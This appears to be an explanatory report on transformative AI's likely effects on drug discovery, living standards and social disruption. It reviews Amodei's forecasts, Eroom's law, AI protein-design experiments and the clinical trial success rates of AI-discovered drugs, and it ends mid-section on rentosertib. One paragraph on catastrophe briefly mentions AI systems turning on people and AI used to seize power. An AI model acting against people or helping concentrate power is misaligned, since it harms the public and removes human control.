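# Faster medicine, new consumer goods and social disruption under transformative AI

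## What gains and what disruption are at issue?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI has not yet had an effect that large, but many of the people building it think it soon will. The benefits they usually describe to the public are faster cures, which would give people longer healthy lives, and consumer goods that are cheaper or entirely new. Change on that scale would also quickly take away jobs, incomes and ways of life that people rely on, since speed is a large part of what makes the gains attractive.

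### Transformative AI and powerful AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning of AI that brings on a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, stresses that the transition would also take far less time than those did. The term describes AI's effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), often used as a synonym, describes a system's ability to do any intellectual task that a person can.

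The Industrial Revolution is a high standard of comparison. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares it with other upheavals and ranks electricity lower. Electricity gave people light bulbs and telephones and spread into nearly every industry, but it did not change long-run trends in health and income as sharply. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war but had much less effect on the rest of the economy.

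Economists sometimes set the threshold for transformative AI at 30% annual growth in total output, about ten times the industrial-age average. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years. Another proposal would call AI transformative once it could do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, and people found other things to do.

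Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers to define the technology by its abilities. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that outdoes a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and programming. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, ordering supplies or directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies at once, each thinking and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI could fit this description and still not be transformative, if factories, drug trials and laws held its effects back. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how much these constraints would limit its effects.

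As of December 2026, AI is fairly close to Amodei's description in mathematics and software. In January, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* described models as only beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, was proved with the use of AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. AI is still further from Amodei's description in open-ended work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents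 finished, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

### How long people live, and what kills them

At 2023 death rates, a newborn could expect to live 73.3 years, 62.8 of them in good health, according to World Health Organization estimates reported in Nairametrics' *Global life expectancy rebounds near pre-COVID-19 level at 73.3 years* (2026). Both figures are slightly below their 2019 levels because the pandemic, at its peak, undid nearly a decade of progress. Since 1950, however, life expectancy has risen by more than 20 years for both sexes, according to the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international study of deaths and illness, cited in Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*. United Nations projections for 2026, listed in *All countries* from France's demographic institute, INED, put life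 expectancy at 80.1 years in Northern America and 64.4 in Africa.

About 61 million people died in 2023. The table below lists the seven largest causes from WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), along with what Amodei expects for each within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. He calls this forecast the "compressed 21st century".

| Cause of death | Deaths in 2023 | Amodei's forecast |
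|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) | 9.5 million | Better treatment |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | No specific forecast |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting lung damage, often from smoking) | 3.6 million | No specific forecast |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 million | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections |
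| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | Prevention of Alzheimer's; existing damage may stay |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | Better treatment |
| Cancers of the lung and airways | 1.8 million | A fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths |

Amodei's forecast is vaguest about heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease, which cause about a third of all deaths. He argues that most such illnesses look easier to tackle than cancer or Alzheimer's, and that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half. The claim about heart disease can only be true of some countries or of deaths per head. Between 2000 and 2023, the number of heart deaths fell by 18% in rich countries but rose by 3.0 million worldwide.

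Amodei's boldest forecast is that the human lifespan could double, to about 150 years. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy rose from roughly 40 to 75 over the twentieth century. That gain was of similar size, but it came mostly from preventing children's deaths from disease. A lifespan of 150 would require drugs that slow ageing itself, and nobody has shown that any drug does this in people. Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to make his list of forecasts, and he expects it to be wrong in its details. He also runs a company that sells AI, and says that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up its benefits.

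Deaths have been shifting towards the diseases of age. Noncommunicable diseases accounted for 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, and dementia rose from the nineteenth leading cause to the fifth. In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes are still infections or other communicable conditions, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, for which good drugs already exist. Some deaths have little to do with missing medicines. The Global Burden of Disease study found deaths rising among adolescents and young adults in the Americas, mainly from suicide, drugs and alcohol.

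All of these rankings are less certain than they look. WHO acknowledges in *World Health Statistics 2026* that it has meaningful information on the cause of only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths, and it has to estimate the rest.

### How a drug gets to patients

New drugs take a long time to develop. Researchers usually start with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity drives a disease. Statins, for instance, block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target. They may screen many thousands and then rework the best few so that the drug reaches the right tissue, lasts long enough there and does not poison the patient. Tests in cells and animals follow. These steps commonly take three to six years.

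Testing in people has three stages:

- **Phase I** is mainly about safety. Doctors give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, and raise the dose in steps while they watch for harm. It usually takes some months, sometimes longer.
- **Phase II** brings in patients, from several dozen to a few hundred, and looks for the first signs of benefit and the best dose. It can take up to two years or so.
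- **Phase III** is for proof of benefit. Hundreds or thousands of patients receive, by lot, either the new drug or the best existing treatment (or a dummy pill), and researchers compare the groups. One to four years is usual.

The company then sends its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which typically takes six months to a year to decide whether to approve the drug. The whole path from target to approval usually takes ten to fifteen years. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I are never approved.

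In drug development, choosing a target and designing a molecule is largely thinking and laboratory work, while most of the time in a trial is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see whether they get better or worse. Amodei notes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, on animals months, and on people years, or decades if the outcome is slow to appear. So even if AI designs a drug in an afternoon, most of the development time remains.

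### How living standards have been rising

The usual measure of living standards is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. Adjusted for inflation, the world figure rose from just above $11,000 in 1994 to about $21,000 in 2024, according to a chart in RNA News' *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady*. That is roughly 2% a year, which doubles incomes every 35 years. The United States has grown at about the same rate for 150 years, as the economist Charles I. Jones points out in his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Over 150 years, 2% annual growth multiplies income nearly twentyfold.

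Growth has been weaker in the last few years. The World Bank (2026) forecast in June that world output would grow by 2.5% this year. With the world's population growing by about 0.8% a year, that is around 1.7% per person. The Bank also expects that by 2028 developing countries other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without closing any of the income gap with rich ones. Average incomes are below $1,000 a year in the poorest countries and more than 50 times higher in rich ones, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025).

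Growth benefits shoppers by making existing products cheaper and by introducing products that did not exist before, which economists call new goods. A household that replaces its television today can get a larger, sharper set for less than it paid twenty years ago and spend the difference on something else. The telephone was a new good. In 1870 even the richest person could not talk with a sister in another city without travelling, but a few decades later an ordinary middle-class family could.

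The gains from new goods are harder to measure. Statisticians can track the price of a television from year to year, but the telephone had no price in 1870 to compare with later ones. GDP therefore tends to miss much of what a new good is worth to people, and economists who want to measure that value have to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. A pill that prevented Alzheimer's would be a new good at first, then a cheap existing one once its patent expired and rival firms began to copy it.

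Prices fall partly because firms automate tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary study of American industries, estimate that on any given task machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. The gain from moving a task from a person to a machine therefore grows each year, but the move also takes away work that someone did for a living.

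### Disruption and catastrophe

Disruption means losses of work, income, status, security or social order caused by change that is too fast for people and institutions to adjust to. The pace matters as much as the size. If a trade dies out over forty years, its members can retire from it while their children train for something else. If it dies out in three, people in their forties lose their jobs, their status and perhaps their houses, and a town that depended on the trade loses its tax base while still paying for their children's schools.

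Catastrophe means mass death or humanity's loss of control over its own future. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei separates economic disruption from the dangers of AI systems that turn on people, attackers who use AI to kill on a vast scale, and a dictator or company that uses AI to seize power. He says that even if AI did nothing hostile and simply took part in the economy, it could still cause severe disruption through mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. His last category covers the side effects of very fast change, which he thinks could be destabilising in ways that are hard to foresee. A seizure of power is harder to classify, because some people would remain in control and few need die. But it counts as a catastrophe if nobody could ever undo it, because almost everyone would have lost their say in the future.

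Social disruption and catastrophe have to be weighed differently. A government can tax the winners and pay a worker who loses a job, and the worker may find another. The payment may be too small or come too late, but some amount of money would make many such losses tolerable, so it makes sense to ask how much disruption a given gain is worth. No payment can compensate people killed in a catastrophe, and they would not benefit from new cures either. The argument about catastrophe is mostly about how likely it is, which is very uncertain, and how large a risk of it anyone may impose on everyone else. The two are not entirely separate, since a coup may be easier in a country with mass unemployment.

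The gains and losses would often fall on different people. A 70-year-old woman with early signs of dementia has every reason to want research to go as fast as possible, while a 25-year-old translator with rent to pay may reasonably want ten more years to adjust. Neither now has much influence over the pace, which depends largely on a handful of companies and the governments able to regulate them. Amodei himself thinks voluntary steps by companies will not be enough and governments will have to impose some binding rules on everyone, kept as light as possible. This raises the questions of how much disruption is worth accepting for faster cures and better goods, and who should decide.

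## How could AI speed up biomedical research?

Drug companies have been getting less for their research money for most of the past seventy years. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computing) spelt backwards. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes the same trend as the cost of developing a drug doubling every nine years.

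Nobody knows exactly what a new drug costs to develop, because companies publish little about their spending. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites two estimates. Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion from public figures for 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. DiMasi and colleagues estimated about $2.8 billion from confidential figures from ten large companies.

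### Why drug research became less productive

The decline is odd because the tools kept improving. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later chapter for the OECD, notes that DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and machines that screen huge libraries of compounds all spread widely or became far cheaper over the same decades. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have roughly doubled since, but spending rose much faster. The decline gave way to a modest improvement around 2010, after companies had turned towards rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. As a result, each new drug now has fewer eligible patients.

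Past success explains part of the fall. Once rivals can copy a drug, its price often settles at about a tenth of the original. A new antidepressant then has to beat cheap pills that already work. Scannell and his co-authors call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because few people would pay for new songs if they could have all the Beatles' records for free and never tired of them. Generic copies rose from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Companies have therefore moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research mostly failed.

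Regulators also demand more evidence than they used to. Yao (2021), in notes titled *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, lists this as one of three main causes of the decline in drug R&D efficiency. Few people would want to undo all of these requirements. Scannell points out that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as experimental material, which may have been extremely productive but would horrify people now.

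Researchers once gave a compound to a sick animal to see whether it recovered. Later, companies tended to pick a single target and screen compounds against it, often without understanding the disease well enough to know whether the target was the right one. According to Scannell and colleagues, quoted on the science blog Nintil, antibiotic tests of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against single targets in the late 1990s.

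Scannell's own explanation rests on what he calls predictive validity. A laboratory model, such as a mouse with a transplanted tumour, has high predictive validity if it ranks drugs in the same order that tests in patients would. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1, a change many researchers would think too small to notice, can matter more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many compounds. Good models also become redundant once they have led to effective drugs. Tests in infected animals correctly identified the antibiotics that cured people, those drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the field, which left them with the diseases that have poor models.

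Scannell and Bosley are wary of the more familiar explanation that earlier researchers already made the easy discoveries. This explanation can be circular, because the usual evidence that a discovery was easy is that someone made it cheaply.

AI that designs molecules should help a great deal if companies are short of good molecules, but it will help much less if they mainly lack a way to tell which molecules will work in people. Scannell expected AI's overall effect to be modest in the near term because of this second problem. He was thinking of AI mostly as statistical pattern recognition, which needs plenty of data resembling the real problem, and he called the data "lousy" for the diseases that still lack good drugs.

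### Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that we should instead imagine AI as a virtual biologist that does the whole job. It would choose questions, design experiments, and carry them out by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. It would also invent new ways of measuring things.

To judge how much AI would help, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains little by hiring another pilot, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei asks how much faster a field would move if it had far more intelligence, and what would then hold it back.

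He thinks the return in biology is high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress, and most of these discoveries are broad tools or techniques. His most frequent example is CRISPR, which lets researchers cut DNA at a chosen place. Such tools give scientists precise control over living cells even when they do not understand everything else happening in them. He says the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these tools.

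He then argues that a shortage of insight has been holding these discoveries back. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people several times over, which would be surprising if success came from long random searches. Many began as cheap side projects, and some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR occurs naturally in bacteria, but it took them another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing.

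Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams can pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that scientists could make hundreds of them by connecting facts that biologists already have. If powerful AI raised the rate from one a year to ten, five to ten years would bring discoveries that would otherwise take 50 to 100. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the 25 years was a wait for data. Japanese researchers noticed the repeating stretches of bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for until 2005, when several groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched that of viruses. Those groups needed databases with enough viral DNA to make the comparison, so a cleverer biologist in 1990 might have been stuck too. The years after 2005 fit Amodei's account better.

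If new tools account for half of progress, as Amodei estimates, and the rest continued at its present pace, ten times as many tools would make progress only five and a half times faster. He reaches a tenfold speedup by assuming that the rest would speed up too. That seems reasonable for laboratory work that uses the tools, but less so for work whose pace depends on how fast a disease develops.

Dattani and Trefethen, who present the podcast *Hard Drugs*, offer xanomeline as further evidence that good ideas have gone unused. Researchers tested the drug against Alzheimer's in the 1990s and saw that it reduced patients' hallucinations, which suggested a use in schizophrenia. But it acts on a type of receptor found in both the brain and the gut, and it caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they shelved it. Years later, other researchers combined it with trospium, which blocks those receptors outside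 the brain, and the combination won approval as a schizophrenia treatment in 2024. Trefethen says that whenever a new use for an old drug turns up, he wonders why nobody thought of it sooner. He hopes AI will find more of these uses, provided it has access to the case reports and doctors' notes that often contain the clues.

Amodei stops at a tenfold speedup because adding more thinkers does not shorten some delays. Experiments take time, equipment takes time to build, and researchers need a certain number of rounds to learn things they could not have worked out by logic. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones. If a project needs five rounds of three-month mouse experiments, each building on the one before, it will take fifteen months whether one scientist works on it or a million copies of an AI. But the million copies could run many projects side by side, so Amodei can imagine 1,000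 years of progress in five to ten years, though he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one.

### Slow cells and missing measurements

Sceptics think that laboratories will hit these delays much sooner than Amodei expects. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's November 2024 reply to Amodei, describes the ordinary work of a biology laboratory. Researchers constantly need to copy a piece of DNA and insert it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. A single human gene, made to order, costs several hundred dollars. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen further since 2020.

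Biologists also know less about cells than outsiders tend to assume. If a researcher moves a gene from a plant into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. The function of hundreds of *E. coli*'s roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes is still unknown, even though it is the most studied microbe. When scientists deleted the gene for Akt1, an important protein, from mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

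AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of AI in biology. A 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, explained why that success is hard to repeat. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a large and tidy collection of shapes that scientists had measured over decades, and scientists already had ways to check its answers. There is no equivalent for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Much of the data researchers would need does not exist yet, because it has to come from living bodies that fall ill and recover at their own speed. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives the example of measuring how long a primate lives, which no laboratory can do quickly or in large numbers.

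Robots would help less than one might hope. Kimmel says that they still struggle with biology experiments, in which a person makes many small decisions based on faint signals. McCarty cites an example from Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch the leak, a robot would have to notice an oily film that should not be there.

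Mahajan makes a different complaint in *AI After Drug Development*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*. He works at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer treatments, and he says that drug developers usually have interesting ideas but lack an affordable way to test them. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and he would count it a success if better predictions of which patients will respond could bring that down to 70%. Six times as many drugs would then work, even if the drugs themselves were no better. But the predictions require data from people, which are the hardest to get. Companies that ran past trials often took one or two measurements from each tissue sample, and some of the samples are gone.

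People have also claimed success too early in this field before. Dattani cites a list by the biologist Claus Wilke of problems that scientific papers made to look solved: designing new protein shapes by 2003, predicting how proteins dock together by 2003, and designing enzymes by 2008. Researchers are still working on all of them. Nintil quotes an August 1981 magazine article on drug design with computers, which promised that chemists would stop wasting months on compounds with little chance of working.

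Amodei accepts most of the physical limits that McCarty describes but argues that intelligence can find ways around them over time. AI might design experiments in cells that replace experiments in animals, build better instruments, or learn more from a first round of tests so that the second can be smaller. Human researchers already do this. McCarty describes a technique, Live-seq, that draws off about a trillionth of a litre of fluid from a cell and leaves it alive, whereas *Transformer* says that measuring what is in a cell kills it. Mahajan mentions that Recursion, a drug company, stopped staining its cells with dyes, which usually meant killing them first, and now photographs living cells from hour to hour and week to week.

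McCarty thinks people could remove the bottlenecks he describes without AI, but would probably do it faster with it. He differs from Amodei mainly on the order of events. McCarty expects biologists to need better experiments and data before AI can do its best work, while Amodei expects AI to help get them.

Scannell's account partly supports Amodei. If a slightly better disease model is worth more than a hundredfold increase in screening, then an AI that improved such models would be far more valuable than one that designed molecules. But checking a new model against what happens in patients is slow. It also pays badly, because once a company has shown in early trials that a mechanism works, its competitors can use that knowledge for free. Cheaper research labour would lower the cost of building better models, but companies would still struggle to earn much from them.

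### What AI has done in the laboratory

A full test of Amodei's claim would be whether an AI can invent something as useful as CRISPR, or whether a disease model can predict patient outcomes much better than today's models. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 test smaller parts of the claim.

In May 2025 FutureHouse reported that it had used Robin, a set of AI agents, to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin did most of the thinking, and people ran the tests on human retinal cells in dishes. After reading the literature, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris and suggested drugs to try. It then analysed the results and proposed the next round of tests, which led to ripasudil, an existing eye drug. The tests measured how much material the cells swallowed, so they did not show whether the drug would save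 anyone's sight.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further in early 2026 by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, a method that avoids some of the waiting McCarty complains about. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Ginkgo's staff prepared materials and supervised. After about 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by about 40%. The problem suited AI because each test was quick and cheap and gave a clear number, which is true of few questions about Alzheimer's.

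OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an earlier project in which the company built GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on proteins. The model redesigned proteins that turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. In the laboratory, cells given the new versions showed more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells with the natural proteins, according to oskarpearson's summary, *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. These markers are signs that a cell is changing, and the laboratory result is still some way from a treatment for ageing.

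OpenAI's most recent result, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), describes how its general-purpose models did much of the work of designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists normally use specialised AI models for this work, each of which takes particular inputs and needs an expert to run it. In the main experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, some of them involved in cancer or immune disease, and marked where on each one a new small protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes of the new proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed a chain of amino acids (the protein's building blocks) for each shape, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's research partner, Onava, then tested the chosen candidates in the laboratory.

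The table gives the numbers from this and the other laboratory tests, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

| What the model had to design | Tested | Attached to target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes for small proteins, five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for known small proteins: target MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
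| The same: target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| The same: target PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| Sequences for three entirely new shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The high rates come mostly from reworking proteins that already bound their targets. Designing proteins from scratch was harder, and success varied by target. Of the 35 successes in the first row, 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

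Specialised models have higher reported success rates than OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Biohub, a research organisation, used its ESMFold2 model in 2026 to design proteins against five cancer and immune targets. The computer search took days rather than months. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) reports that between 36% and 88% of the small proteins attached to their targets, as did between 15% and 29% of the antibody-like ones. These percentages are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they depend on the targets, how strictly each team filters its designs before testing and what it counts as attachment. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, another specialised model, also reported higher rates than GPT-6.2's.

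Researchers can switch GPT-6 from one protein task to another by changing the written instructions, without retraining it, which makes it closer to Amodei's virtual biologist than to a tool built for one task. It remains clearly weak at predicting a protein's complete structure, and Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

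Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's main evidence against this is a pair of sequences that the model proposed for the same new shape. The two sequences differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding, which makes simple copying less likely, at least in that case.

Even a model that designed perfect binders would speed up only an early part of drug research. Mahajan thought that earlier software, such as BindCraft, had already come close to solving binder design for well-studied targets. Onava's tests showed whether proteins attached to their targets, but a protein that attaches to PD-L1, which some cancers use to hide from the immune system, may still fail to shrink a tumour or may harm the patient. Finding that out requires tests in animals and then in people.

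## How have drugs discovered with AI done in patients?

An AI-discovered drug is one for which researchers found the biological target, the molecule or both with substantial help from AI. According to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that works on AI in the life sciences, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any such drug by October 2026. One is waiting for the FDA's decision and a few others are in Phase III, so most of the evidence on how these drugs do in people comes from Phase I and II trials, where the numbers are small.

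There is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as discovered with AI, and regulators do not record how much it contributed. Anyone who counts these drugs has to decide case by case, often relying on what a company says about its own research.

### Pass rates in Phase I and Phase II

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of these drugs' trial results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They looked at "AI-native" biotech companies, which build their research around AI from the start. By the end of 2023, 24 of these companies' molecules had completed Phase I and 21 had passed, a rate of 87.5%, which is far above the industry's usual 40% to 65%. Ten had completed Phase II and four had passed, as Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025) note in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision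 Medicine*. Jayatunga and colleagues described this 40% rate as comparable to the historical average.

The Phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If each drug had a 52% chance of passing, a common estimate for the industry, 21 or more of 24 would pass less than once in a thousand tries. The Phase II result is much weaker evidence. The 40% pass rate is above the 29% that some analysts estimate for the industry, but ten ordinary drugs with a 29% chance each would produce four or more passes about a third of the time.

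Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, attribute the gap between the phases to what each one tests. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule gets into the blood, stays there long enough and does no serious harm at a useful dose. Those properties depend largely on its chemistry, which AI can learn from records of many earlier molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the target makes patients better. A molecule can block its target as intended and leave the patient just as ill if the target was not driving the disease.

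The biologist and AI researcher Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, says the industry is getting good at making molecules that act on a chosen biological target, but often chooses the wrong target. Shaywitz (2026), who quotes Koller in *AI in Drug R&D*, adds that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market.

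The AI companies' results may also look better than they should. Andreas Bender, a researcher in computational drug discovery, says that most AI programmes work on established biology (cited in Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*). If earlier drugs have acted on the same protein in people, developers know roughly what side effects to expect and what dose to try. Known targets ought to help in Phase II as well, so an ordinary pass rate there is a little more disappointing than it looks.

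The mix of diseases also affects success rates. Singhera and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 35% of cancer drugs passed Phase I and 21% passed Phase II between 2017 and 2025. A group of companies with few cancer drugs would therefore beat the industry average without being any better at finding drugs. The companies were also not a random sample, and they chose which molecules to test in a period when investors were paying for signs of progress.

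### What later counts add

In May 2026 the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a large clinical-trials company, published a fairer comparison, matching AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs from companies of similar size. The AI group's Phase I success rate over the latest three years was 75%, which Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, calls a substantial advantage. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. The sample is small because IQVIA included only drugs for which it could verify that AI was involved. For most of these drugs, AI had helped design a molecule for a known target. Industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before.

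Other recent figures add limited evidence. PitchBook, a financial data company, reported a Phase II success rate of 40% for AI companies, against 29% for the industry, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But the AI figure is based on only ten completed trials, and PitchBook's numbers match the 2024 count so closely that they may be based on the same drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45%, also based on limited data.

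Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, has the broadest count, with 117 drugs and other treatments from 63 companies. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 60 of them had completed Phase I and only 8 had completed Phase II, though completing a phase doesn't mean the treatment succeeded in it. Jayatunga and colleagues had found more Phase II completions two years earlier, which shows how much these counts depend on which drugs are included.

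A paper by Bender and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026 called evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Feng Ren, co-chief executive of Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, said in September that AI-discovered drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate than conventional ones, mainly because so few had completed late-stage development (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

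### What the pass rates would mean for approvals

To find a drug's overall chance of approval, we multiply its chances at each step. Across the industry in the 2010s, about 52% of drugs passed Phase I. Of those, 29% passed Phase II, then 58% passed Phase III, and regulators approved 91% of the ones that got as far as an application:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

About 8% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI design methods, gives 7.9%. The table changes the first two success rates and keeps the last two fixed, since no group of AI-discovered drugs has been through those last two steps.

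| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Approved, of those entering Phase I | Drugs tested per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 52% | 29% | 8% | 12.6 |
| IQVIA's Phase I rate for AI drugs | 75% | 29% | 11% | 8.7 |
| The 2024 count's Phase I rate | 87.5% | 29% | 13% | 7.5 |
| Every drug passes Phase I | 100% | 29% | 15% | 6.5 |
| The 2024 count's rates for both phases | 87.5% | 40% | 18% | 5.4 |

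On the most hopeful evidence, a company would get a little over twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. The Boston Consulting Group, where the 2024 analysis originated, also assumed that Phase III would go as it had in the past, and concluded that the net effect was positive but modest, according to the economics site ProMarket. A doubling, if real, seems more than modest, but it is far short of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects, which would also need better tools and many more good candidates.

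The 18% figure is very uncertain because it depends on those ten Phase II drugs. Four passes out of ten are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 12% to 74% (the 95% confidence interval). Using those two rates in the calculation gives an overall approval rate of 6% to 34%.

The table also shows the limit of making molecules safer. Even if no drug ever failed Phase I again, 85% of candidates would still fail later. Doubling the Phase II success rate, with the other phases at their historical rates, would raise overall success slightly more than a perfect Phase I would. Bender and his co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development, and also found that better results around Phase II mattered most. Shaywitz says much AI work nevertheless focuses on the earlier step of finding molecules that act on a target, because data for that step are plentiful.

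The multiplication assumes that the extra drugs getting through Phase I are as good as the ones that got through before. If AI were only helping weak drugs pass a safety test, more drugs would fail in Phase II, after companies had spent more on them. Roland takes the steady Phase II success rate in IQVIA's figures as a sign that this is not happening.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find a new biological idea that helps patients. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until the patient can no longer breathe properly. Half of patients die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not stop or reverse it.

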